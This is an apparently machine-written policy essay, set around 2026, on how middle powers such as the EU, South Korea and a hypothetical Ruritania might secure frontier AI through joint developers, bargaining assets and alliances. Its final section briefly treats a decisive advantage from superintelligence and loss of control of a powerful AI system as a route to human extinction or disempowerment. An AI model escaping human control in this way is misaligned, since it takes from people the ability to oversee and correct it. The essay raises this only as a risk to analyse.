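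So far the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. If the EU paid its full 17% share of equipment costs, €1 billion would support about €6 billion of equipment, while a single site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that bids for one part of the tender were due on 3 December, and that the EU had moved the other deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to find their share. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028.

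Europe's AI gigafactories will use American chips, as Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) points out. The rules also let large American cloud companies sign up as anchor customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Europe may need those customers to make the sites profitable, but a gigafactory leased mostly to Microsoft would do little for European developers who need somewhere to train a model.

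South Korea has gone further with models. In June 2025 it started a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Four teams were left by August 2026. The government then eliminated the start-up Motif, although it had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

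Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts' and users' opinions made up the rest. The ministry praised Motif's technology but said judges found the model less usable than the others. That may be a fair reason to drop Motif, since officials won't use a model they dislike, but the decision left the project without its best performer on outside tests.

By October the best model on the index, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, so the 95% target would have been 55. Motif's August score was 81% of the leader's, and the three surviving teams' scores were between 53% and 64% of it. The comparison is rough because the scores are two months apart and Artificial Analysis revises its index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 55.

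Funding explains part of the gap. In *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, an article for the Korean news site inews24, 안 (2026) reported that the three teams would share chips worth about 120 billion won (roughly $80 million) over six months. The government is due to pick two finalists in February 2027. In March it plans to start a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won (a little over $3 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says both programmes will go ahead, but nobody has explained how they will divide the work.

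Japan is focusing on AI for robots and factories. Noetra, a company backed by 44 firms and organisations, is developing models that can interpret and act in the physical world. It plans a general version around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030, so neither can be evaluated yet. Its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Washington could refuse to license. Sakana, a Tokyo AI company, sells a model called Fugu Ultra that it advertises as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. The slogan shows that the Fable shutdown created a market for such models, but not how good Fugu Ultra is.

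India's best-known effort is Sarvam, a start-up with government support that trains models on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. The government's wider AI programme, approved in 2024, has a budget of a little over $1 billion, and in 2025 it offered Sarvam access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. One of Sarvam's models that year was adapted from a Mistral model. Woodward and Rogoyski judge India's approach by how many people it reaches rather than how close it gets to the frontier, a sensible measure for a country with dozens of languages that American companies serve badly. But India still relies on foreign chips and on Emirati financing for a supercomputer.

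Mistral, in France, is the strongest independent developer in Europe. In 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, but its models are still below the frontier threshold. According to Brookings, it is now expanding into renting out computing power and hosting other developers' models. It depends on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. Hosting may be a good business, and European governments that want a fallback need a European company that can run one. But the expansion also suggests that selling a second-best model does not pay well enough on its own.

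### Import, or build together

Leicht first argued, in *Import Imperatives* in early 2026, that middle powers need frontier AI and can't make it, so they should buy it through long-term deals backed by governments. He said they were behind on capital, energy, chips and talent, and that even their most ambitious projects would only match what America had the year before. He put little hope in a new method that needs less computing power, because the companies with the most computing power are also best placed to find one. He knew that a supplier might cut its customers off, but he thought this was a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

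The Fable shutdown undermined that reasoning. A threat to American credibility deters only a government that is thinking about its allies, and Washington had cut them off as a side effect of a domestic dispute. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written days after the order, says that no economic incentive truly binds such an administration. He argues that if the best systems also give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, a country must own one or be at the mercy of those that do. Allied democracies would then have to build a frontier developer together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

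He did not say that they should start at once, and he expected the project not to happen. He wrote that readers could take the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless. In his 80,000 Hours interview that same week, he still preferred a trade in which allies build data centres for American companies and get guaranteed access to their models. He would change his mind if the United States blocked such deals or stopped sending chips to allied data centres, and if politicians wanted the project. The November chip rule did not meet the first condition, because it does not single out Canada, Australia or any European country for extra licences.

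He estimated the costs himself and warned that they could be off by a lot.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters on side, such as cheaper electricity and money for host regions | $80 billion |
| Pay for about 3,000 staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
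| Buying about half of the existing industry, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion a gigawatt, the data centres would cost $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht's figure is higher because he expects an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market to pay a premium.

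*Blueprint for multinational AI development*, an Oxford paper from November 2025, was more hopeful. It argued that middle-sized economies could probably train frontier models within a few years by coordinating the computing power they already had, had planned or could access, though they would need much more investment to keep up. Leicht's plan needs far more computing power. Its 3 million Blackwells equal nearly 7 million H100s by raw speed, while all the countries outside the United States and China together have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, based on Stanford HAI's world total.

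### Ruritania's share

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Their combined GDP is about $25 trillion, and the project would cost them 0.5% of that, or $125 billion a year. If Ruritania were one of the members and paid in proportion to its GDP, its share would be $7.5 billion a year, or $150 per citizen. If Britain, Japan and South Korea also joined, combined GDP would rise to about $35 trillion and Ruritania's share would fall to about $5.4 billion.

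Ruritania's share of the project, $7.5 billion a year, equals what it would lose, on the assumptions used earlier, if it went without foreign models for a whole year. As insurance, the project therefore makes sense for Ruritania only if a cut-off would do much more damage than that. Leicht likewise proposes it only for a world where the frontier is decisive. Catching up would bring some benefit even without a cut-off. On the earlier estimates, closing a permanent three-month gap would be worth about $3.75 billion a year, half of Ruritania's share, and closing a 6.5-month gap would be worth about $8 billion a year.

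The sum leaves out several costs:

- The price of waiting. In June Leicht said that a start six months later would cost at least $100 billion more. Those six months have passed, and at $600 billion Ruritania would pay $9 billion a year.
- Everything after the fourth year. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2027 and costs keep rising 2.4 times a year, one in 2030 would cost $14 billion.
- Serving the public. The plan keeps costs down partly by having few users at first. If every worker in the member countries used the model as heavily as Ruritania's officials were assumed to, that alone could take about half of the project's chips.
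- Members who leave. If countries with a fifth of the combined GDP dropped out, and the others made up the money, Ruritania's share would rise to about $9.4 billion.
- American retaliation. Suppose Ruritania sells $90 billion of goods a year to the United States, and new tariffs cut that by a tenth. It would lose $9 billion in sales, more than its share of the project.

Leicht's total also leaves out income. The members would own the company, and a working frontier developer could be worth a great deal. He compares this to Airbus, where governments took the early risk. But he doubts Europeans would be good at selling the product, and expects governments to subsidise it for some time.

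### Chips, people, partners and time

The joint plan is weakest on chips, because the rest of it depends on buying 3 million of them from Nvidia, which needs the American government's permission to sell them. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the project to gain customers, and that members could threaten to withhold machines and materials that American chip production needs. He admits that members would then be using up some of their best bargaining assets to protect the project.

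Recruiting talent is a smaller obstacle, but it is expensive. Leicht would recruit mostly from American labs, partly because staff would bring their employers' methods. Seven founders would get packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, and about 150 senior researchers would earn $5 million to $8 million a year. Recruiting may have become easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone.

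AI agents do much of the work in a frontier lab, however, and the best ones are American. Anthropic already restricts using its most advanced models to develop rival ones. In June, Leicht thought that starting with Chinese open-weight agents would make catching up much harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made that approach more practical.

European projects usually fail on governance. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and after years of work it produced no competitor to the American cloud companies. Leicht's design takes the same lesson to an extreme. Members would pay in most of their money at the start and could not take it back. A private company run like a frontier lab would do the work, and each government would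 deal with it through one senior official. Brookings prefers to begin with a small joint project around Noetra and require a supermajority for big spending decisions, so that one country could not block them.

Washington could break up either arrangement by offering one member a better deal. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they value their relations with the United States. Raising the money would also be slow. Every member state must agree to big changes to the EU's budget, and Brookings notes that repayment of the EU's pandemic borrowing technically begins in 2028.

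Leicht guesses that the project could release a frontier model within about two years of its launch. If it started in January 2027, that would mean early 2029, and the model would have to match the best ones available then. Governments can build quickly when they feel threatened. Germany built gas terminals in ten months after Russia cut supplies in 2022, though those used known technology and had customers waiting.

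The United States could react in ways unrelated to AI. Leicht worries about tariffs and about intelligence sharing, especially over Ukraine. Brookings also lists conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts as possible responses. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter to say that countries which sign the Pax Silica declaration cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter does not mention China, so it could cover a joint developer run by allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Leicht thinks Europe's record could help, because Americans may not take the project seriously enough to stop it until the chips have arrived.

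*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's Substack reply to Leicht's essay, suggests that countries first form the coalition to bargain together for access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. Both plans fail if Washington draws members away one by one, so trying the cheaper one first would show whether the coalition can hold before anyone spends $500 billion. The drawback is that Leicht expects building to become more expensive over time, and a year of failed bargaining could add $200 billion to the bill.

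### When a national champion does harm

Many governments will settle for a national developer that follows the frontier at a distance. Leicht thinks this solves the wrong problem. If the United States restricts access to the best models and they matter enormously, a model some months behind is no help, and if access stays open, a country is better off importing. But this argument leaves out temporary interruptions like the one that has already happened. It lasted 18 days, and a weaker model would have kept most offices working. An open-weight model can also do that job for much less money. A home-built model is worth the cost mainly if new open-weight models stop being released, or for work in which the government will not trust a foreign developer.

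A national champion becomes harmful when the government starts protecting it, for example by putting extra rules on foreign models, giving tax breaks to firms that buy the local one, or reserving public contracts for it. Suppose Ruritania, with a GDP of $1.5 trillion, pays its champion $200 million a year and requires firms that produce a tenth of GDP to use a model 12 months behind the best. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, those firms get the gains a year late, which lowers annual output by about $1.5 billion. This loss is more than seven times the subsidy but doesn't appear in any budget.

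The other danger is that a failing national champion delays other measures. Leicht thinks such a project is worse than having no plan, because it fails slowly. When a shock such as the Fable order comes, ministers can say the project is dealing with it and put off negotiating for access or installing a fallback. The project is also hard to cancel, because that would mean admitting the money was wasted.

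There are early signs that an outsider can check:

- The champion's lag behind the best models grows from one release to the next.
- Few customers choose it unless a rule or a subsidy pushes them to.
- The government stops publishing comparisons with foreign models, or changes the tests after a bad result.
- Staff quietly use foreign tools for the work that matters.
- Ministers answer questions about access to frontier models by talking about the champion.

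Leicht advises giving champions limited support that does not come at the expense of imports, and ending it if they need ever more cash. This conflicts with Brookings' proposal for binding purchase commitments, which are meant to give local suppliers customers they might not otherwise win. Brookings limits the damage by confining the commitments to systems where control matters more than quality, and by allowing members to build on American or Chinese open-weight models. Ruritania could go further by making its champion compete every year against an open-weight model on real cases. The grid operator could accept a somewhat weaker system in return for local control, up to a limit fixed in advance, while a furniture exporter should be free to buy whatever works best.

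## What a country can offer or withhold in return

Fallbacks and home-built models limit the damage from a cut-off, while a bargaining asset is meant to prevent one. Governments often treat a large market share as proof that they have such an asset. In November 2022 Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said the United States could not simply impose export rules on her country, "because the Americans need us too", but it did so in October 2023.

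### How to value an asset

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the Dutch claim in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former American and Dutch officials. Dylan concluded that an asset gives a middle power leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace it, withholding it would hurt the leading power more than the owner, and the owner can withstand retaliation for long enough, including in unrelated fields such as defence.

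Stockpiles matter too, because an embargo does no harm until they run out. So does the government's power to make its own company stop selling. A rough formula combines all of this. Let *h* be the monthly harm to the frontier state once its stocks are gone, *s* the months the stocks last, *r* the months it needs to find a replacement, and *w* the months the country can bear its own losses. Let *q* be the chance, as the other government sees it, that the country will go through with the threat. The threat is then worth about

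*q* × *h* × (the smaller of *r* and *w*, minus *s*).

A country might withhold a good that the frontier state would need 24 months to replace. If the country can hold out for six months and the frontier state has enough stocks for four, the frontier state faces a shortage for two months. If the stocks last longer than the country can hold out, the threat gives the country no leverage, however large its market share.

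Most governments can stop exports by refusing a licence, but *q* falls if the company has moved production abroad or been bought by a foreigner. In his 80,000 Hours interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht urges governments to screen foreign purchases of chip suppliers and robotics factories now, because American investors may recognise their future value before the host governments do.

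An offer is safer than a threat, since Washington has little reason to punish it. But the country loses its leverage once it has delivered everything, so it should deliver in instalments and make each one depend on continued access to AI. The Emirates did roughly the opposite when they gave up Chinese partners before most of their chips arrived.

### The Dutch machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, where Nikon of Japan is its only competitor. In 2022 the United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling the DUV machines to China, which would lose them a lot of business. The former officials told Dylan that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure.

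At first the Dutch seemed to bargain well. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, which a senior American official called a "down payment" to win over allies. The Dutch made a private deal in January 2023 but did not impose controls until June, and licences issued in September let ASML keep shipping into the new year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

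Dylan's interviews suggest that little of this was leverage. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024 after the Americans objected to the volume of shipments. In October 2023 Washington had claimed jurisdiction over some less advanced DUV machines if they contained any American parts, and the Dutch adopted matching controls a year later. Washington could have imposed a broader rule from the start, a possibility one official called a "pistol on the table". None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They waited mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

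ASML also depends on the United States. It makes its EUV machines under an American government licence, and a subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light source. If the Dutch withheld the machines, Washington could withhold the parts needed to build them.

The Dutch case doesn't show what an embargo would achieve, because the Dutch never threatened one. They were also bargaining over sales to China, and a government might take more risks to keep its hospitals and army supplied with AI. But an administration that cared less about alliances would probably resort to coercion sooner.

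### China's rare earths

China has a similar market position in rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors and missiles. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Donald Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In June China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States agreed to lift its new curbs on exports such as chip-design software.

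China announced much wider controls in October, covering some foreign goods that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year, while the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries.

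The formula explains why this worked better than owning ASML. Manufacturers had only weeks of stock, new mines and refineries take years to build, and officials in Beijing decide on each licence. Most importantly, China could bear the retaliation because it has a huge home market and no American troops defending it. No middle power has all of these advantages.

Withholding an asset also makes it less valuable, because the countries that depend on it look for other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, the Pentagon agreed that July to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that South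 Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Japan lifted the curbs nearly four years later, in 2023, when a new government in Seoul offered to settle the dispute with Korean money. The change of president probably did more to bring about that offer than the curbs did.

### What the other middle powers hold

The table applies the formula's questions to seven assets. The times are rough judgements, since nobody has tried most of these threats.

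| Asset | When its loss would hurt | Time to replace it | Main retaliation risk | Can the government order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines | Over a year for new ones, but weeks or months if engineers stopped servicing old ones | Many years | American parts for ASML | Yes, by export licence |
| Taiwan's advanced chips | Weeks to months | Years | American help against China | Yes, by export licence |
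| South Korea's memory | Weeks, during a shortage | Two years or more | Defence, and permits for Korean plants in China | Yes, by export licence |
| Power and sites | At once for a running data centre, slowly for a planned one | Months | The American services that run there | Usually, through permits and the grid |
| Capital | At the next fundraising | Weeks to months | Assets held in the United States | Only for state funds |
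| A large market | As soon as sales stop | Short if other customers are queuing | The AI service itself | Yes, but slowly in the EU |
| Testing expertise | At the next model release | Months | Early access to models | Yes |

An embargo on ASML's machines would take effect slowly. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, projects that about 700 will exist by 2031, which implies roughly 350 today. A six-month embargo would withhold about 35 new machines while the existing ones kept making chips. Withdrawing the engineers who work alongside customers' machines would do harm sooner, but many of those customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would hurt fellow middle powers first.

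Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025 and made around nine in ten of the most advanced chips. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that this bottleneck will stay concentrated. Taiwan has shown that it will use chips against a weaker state. In September 2025 it announced curbs on chip exports to South Africa because Pretoria wanted to move and downgrade Taiwan's office there, and it suspended them two days later when Pretoria offered talks. Taiwan can hardly use the same threat against Washington, because it relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. TSMC's new factories in Arizona will also reduce the harm an embargo could do.

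Of the assets a country could withhold, South Korea's memory chips would probably have the fastest effect. SK Hynix and Samsung together earned 79% of all revenue from high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside AI chips, in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. Micron, an American company, earned the rest. If South Korea cut off supply in a normal market, Micron could gradually fill some of the gap, but memory is now scarce. The research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026. Any large buyer that lost its Korean supply would have to outbid other buyers.

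South Korea also hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Samsung and SK Hynix need Washington's permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. Seoul would therefore do better to offer chips than to withhold them. In a shortage, a promise of priority deliveries is valuable to American companies, and in exchange it could ask for equal access to their AI models.

#### Sites, money and customers

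Data-centre sites give a country something to bargain with because the United States is short of them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters this year at some $670 billion, and says that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition are hindering construction in the United States. But Europe also has grid bottlenecks and slow permits, and its energy costs are higher than in the United States, according to ECFR's *Fast energy*.

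A host could also threaten sites already in use. Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, said in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil. The damage would depend on Europe's share of the world's compute, which the forecast puts at a little under 5% in 2031, or about 17.5 of 373 gigawatts. The world total grows by 73 gigawatts that year, so losing every European site would undo about three months of growth. With the 15% share that Juijn and co-authors want, it would undo nine months. Reaching that share would take another 38 gigawatts, which would cost about $1.5 trillion at the price cited earlier, much of it presumably private money. If the sites mainly serve European customers, a power cut would also hurt Europeans first.

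Money is easier to replace. If Ruritania invested 1% of its GDP, $15 billion, in American AI, that would be about 2% of what the big companies are spending this year. Owning shares also doesn't give an investor the right to use the models. Fortune reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. An investor would have to negotiate access separately, before investing.

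A country's value as a customer is harder to judge. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted during the June restrictions, pointed out that developers recoup much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, and that American data-centre plans assume a worldwide market. Foreign customers as a group therefore have real bargaining power. But Juijn, in Science Business's *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, doubts that American companies would fear losing European customers if compute became very scarce. Anthropic's falling prices suggest that compute is not yet that scarce.

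The European Union can restrict access to its market under a 2023 law against economic coercion, but the procedure can take most of a year, far longer than the 18 days the June cut-off lasted.

Britain's expertise in testing AI models did not win it an exemption in June. Its AI Security Institute is useful to American developers, who want to find dangerous flaws before release, but the American government has its own testers. Britain gains more from what the institute learns about new models than it would from threatening to stop testing them.

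### Ruritania's one supplier

Ruritania's firm sells foreign chipmakers $2 billion of one part each year. If the chipmakers hold four months of stock and would need ten months to approve another supplier, a cutoff would leave them without the part for six months. American companies spend about $56 billion a month on AI clusters. If the shortage held up 5% of that, it would delay $2.8 billion of spending a month. The harm would probably be smaller, because most of the spending would be late rather than lost.

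If Ruritania withheld the part alone, it would lose $167 million a month in sales. American tariffs that cut its exports to the United States by a tenth would cost it another $750 million a month in sales, and losing access to American AI models would cost $625 million. These losses total about $1.5 billion a month, or 1.2% of GDP. If the government could bear them for at most three months, it would give in a month before the chipmakers ran out of parts, so the threat would give it no leverage.

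Suppose Ruritania joins the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in a coalition whose members share each other's losses and refuse to fill the gap when one of them stops selling. If this let Ruritania hold out for nine months, the harm would last five months and total $14 billion. With a 20% chance that Ruritania carries out its threat, the expected harm is $2.8 billion, well above the $750 million concession that, on the earlier estimate, a long cut-off might force Ruritania to make.

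The chipmakers could cheaply weaken this threat by holding four more months of stock, at a one-time cost of about $670 million. That would leave only one month of harm and reduce the threat's value to $560 million. A government that wants to keep this kind of leverage has to track how much stock its customers hold, as well as which other suppliers they could use.

Pooling assets also adds less to the damage a coalition can do than it seems to. An AI chip needs every one of its essential parts, so if South Korea has already stopped supplying memory, withholding Ruritania's part as well does little more damage. Ruritania does add insurance, since some pressure would remain if a bigger member dropped out. But it gets more from the coalition than it contributes, and the others would probably expect it to provide money or data-centre sites as well.

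guywj borrows a list of assets to pool from Judith Dada, who sketched it in The Economist after the Fable shutdown. The list has Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. No such coalition exists, and middle powers have been joining Washington's instead. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, after France had first opposed it. Brookings takes this kind of alignment as the default for countries that have built nothing of their own.

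Even a strong coalition can deter only deliberate decisions, so it would not have deterred the June cut-off of allies, which was a side effect. Leverage might still have shortened the cut-off by giving officials in Washington a reason to end it sooner.

### Chips for access

Davidson's Forethought post proposes the most ambitious bargain. Middle powers would supply chips and back the United States diplomatically and militarily against China in return for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that this is far outside what politicians will discuss today. He also suggests an agreed way for allies to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

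The Chinese option raises *h*, because Washington would lose a supplier and its main rival would gain one. It also lowers *w*. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection, in Taiwan's case against China, and might lose that protection before China had supplied anything. The United States would also try to use its laws to stop them from selling equipment containing American parts, as it did with ASML.

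China has too little to offer for a middle power's plan to switch sides to work. Huawei can't make enough chips to serve many foreign countries, and anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models without switching. CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI's Plumbing* calls a technology partnership with China a potentially "catastrophic mistake", citing lock-in and political pressure after earlier Chinese deals in telecoms, ports and power grids. Keeping a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback gives a middle power much of the benefit of a partnership, with much less risk to its American protection.

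### Factories for access

Leicht prefers mutual dependence to threats. In *Forging a Pax Silica* he argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances stable, so allies need hard leverage over each other. He advises them to sign data-centre contracts with American companies rather than treaties with the US government, because the companies would lobby on behalf of their foreign customers. The companies lobbied in June, but Anthropic still obeyed the order within hours.

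His essay "Alliance Engine", from autumn 2026, applies this to industry. American labs would supply the models, and Europe would supply the factories, industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and loosen rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other, so neither could take all the profit.

Europe 2031 makes a related case for hosting data centres. In its scenario, Europe controls 5% of the world's AI compute and America 80%, so Europe has little leverage to demand access. It responds with sovereignty rules that leave it using weaker systems. In 2027 criminals use an open model as capable as Mythos in a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that had switched to European providers suffer most. Its remedy is to attract far more data centres, including American ones, in exchange for guaranteed access. Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031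 is a bet not a forecast*, expects that Europe would have to offer tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed electricity to attract them. Europe would make many of these concessions before it knew whether the promise of access would hold.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects both plans. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she objects even to calling Europe a middle power, because she thinks the term casts it as a supplicant. She wants Europe to use AI in its industries but to build its own stack to do so. Her main argument, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), is that profits go to whoever has the better alternatives. She argues that a factory deeply integrated with one lab's model has no alternatives, and that no long-term contract will protect it as circumstances change. She points to the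 websites and app makers that built on American platforms and then had to accept the platforms' terms.

She is right that bargaining power shifts after the deal, and the shift can be estimated. Suppose it would cost a Ruritanian machine maker $50 million to move from one lab's model to another. Over a five-year contract, the lab can charge about $10 million a year more than its rivals before the firm gains by leaving. If keeping a second model on some production lines cuts the cost of moving to $10 million, the lab can charge only about $2 million a year more. The lab has thousands of other customers and hardly depends on this one. So the mutual dependence Leicht describes might hold between the American AI industry and German industry as a whole, but it won't protect a single company that signs alone.

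Caffarra and her opponents disagree partly about checkable facts. She thinks the fear of losing frontier models is "a bit hysterical", because open-weight models have narrowed the gap. The measured lag of about three months supports her view for routine factory work and Leicht's where rivals compete closely. A company could find out which applies to it by testing open-weight and frontier models on the same problems from its own plant.

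Caffarra and Silicon Continent also disagree about whether a lab could learn a manufacturer's trade by serving it. Caffarra expects an embedded model to take in everything from designs to customer contracts, and doubts that the information would stay in Europe. Silicon Continent argues that labs will find it hard to profit from such information where companies keep full control of their own data, as machine-tool makers can. Much therefore depends on who runs the servers and whether auditors can check what data leaves them.

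Other disagreements are about priorities, which evidence cannot settle. Even if Leicht is right that integration would make Europe richer, Europeans would still have to decide whether the extra income was worth American control over the software in their factories. Davidson cares most about keeping middle powers strong enough to resist a dominant United States, and would risk the alliance to do it. A South Korean government that cares most about deterring the North could accept all his factual claims and still refuse to take that risk.

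## What changes if one state builds superintelligence

Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips give the Netherlands and South Korea leverage only while American AI companies cannot replace them. A state with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all tasks, might soon design its own substitutes for these products, along with weapons that nobody else could match.

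### A lead that no coalition could resist

The usual definition of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. A state has one if its lead in technology and other strengths is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires the state to be able to hold that position indefinitely. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 would not have met that requirement, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

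*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the change as a move from what scholars call anarchy, a world with no authority above states, to hierarchy. The hierarchies that Lake studied rest on consent, which weaker states can withdraw. Withdrawing consent would achieve nothing against a state with a decisive advantage. Every other country would lose its ability to leave and its means of retaliation at once, and would keep only as much independence as the leader allowed.

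Such a lead could come from automating AI research. Researchers at AI companies propose experiments, run them on scarce chips and decide what to try next, and AI already writes much of the code. If AI took over the rest of this work, the company with the best AI would also have the best researchers. Its models would improve fastest, and the improved models would speed up the next round. A rival a few months behind would have weaker researchers and could fall further behind each month. But cleverer AI would help less if progress depends mainly on how many chips are free for experiments.

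*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* builds on this feedback. If no international agreement stops dangerous development, it expects the superpowers to race, with one of three results:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance.
- A trailing superpower sees that it is about to lose for good and attacks the leader's AI programme, starting a war between major powers.
- Somebody loses control of a powerful AI system, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future.

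The list is short because, in the model, every important military ability comes from skill at AI research. If factories, chips and soldiers matter as much, two superpowers could reach similar AI within months of each other, and neither could dominate.

### The Vassal's Wager as a chain

A middle power that makes the Vassal's Wager by backing one superpower needs four things to go right. The odds below are invented, and each applies only if everything in the rows above it has gone right.

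| What has to happen | Odds | Running total | Final total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patron builds superintelligence first | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| It keeps control of its AI | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| It avoids a great-power war | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| It respects its ally's independence | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The wager has about a 24% chance of succeeding. On these numbers, the patron's victory matters most because it is the least likely of the four conditions. But Ruritania can do little to help its patron win, and the other side might also spare Ruritania if it won.

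Comparing alliance with neutrality is more useful. Suppose that, whoever wins, the odds of keeping control and of avoiding war are 0.7 each, so the chance of both is 0.49. If an allied Ruritania has a 0.8 chance of fair treatment when its patron wins and 0.2 when the rival does, its overall chance of staying independent is 27%. If a neutral Ruritania has a 0.6 chance of fair treatment from one superpower and 0.4 from the other, its overall chance is 25%, so choosing a patron adds about two percentage points. Raising the odds of keeping control and of avoiding war to 0.8 each would add more than eight points for the allied country and nearly as many for the neutral one. The choice of patron matters more if neutrals fare badly. With a 0.3 chance of fair treatment from either winner, neutrality gives only a 15% chance of staying independent.

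The chain also treats its links as separate, although a patron can improve the odds of one by worsening the odds of another. If skipping safety tests raised the patron's chance of winning to 70% but lowered its chance of keeping control to 55%, the wager would succeed 22% of the time instead of 24%, so an ally that encourages the race may be reducing its own chances.

The leading state's respect for its allies is the hardest condition to estimate, because it has to last. A patron with a 99% chance of behaving well each year has an 80% chance of doing so for 22 years and a 37% chance for a century. Patell and Guest give two reasons to distrust a good record. A state's behaviour while others could resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't, and its leaders and their aims will change.

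Finally, this argument depends on one state gaining a decisive advantage from AI. If none ever does, a country that gave up its bargaining assets to help its patron would face ordinary dependence without those assets to bargain with.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's Forethought essay describes a way to dominate without conquest. Today's leading economies double in size roughly every 30 years, and if all of them grow at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson models this with the formula

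*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster.

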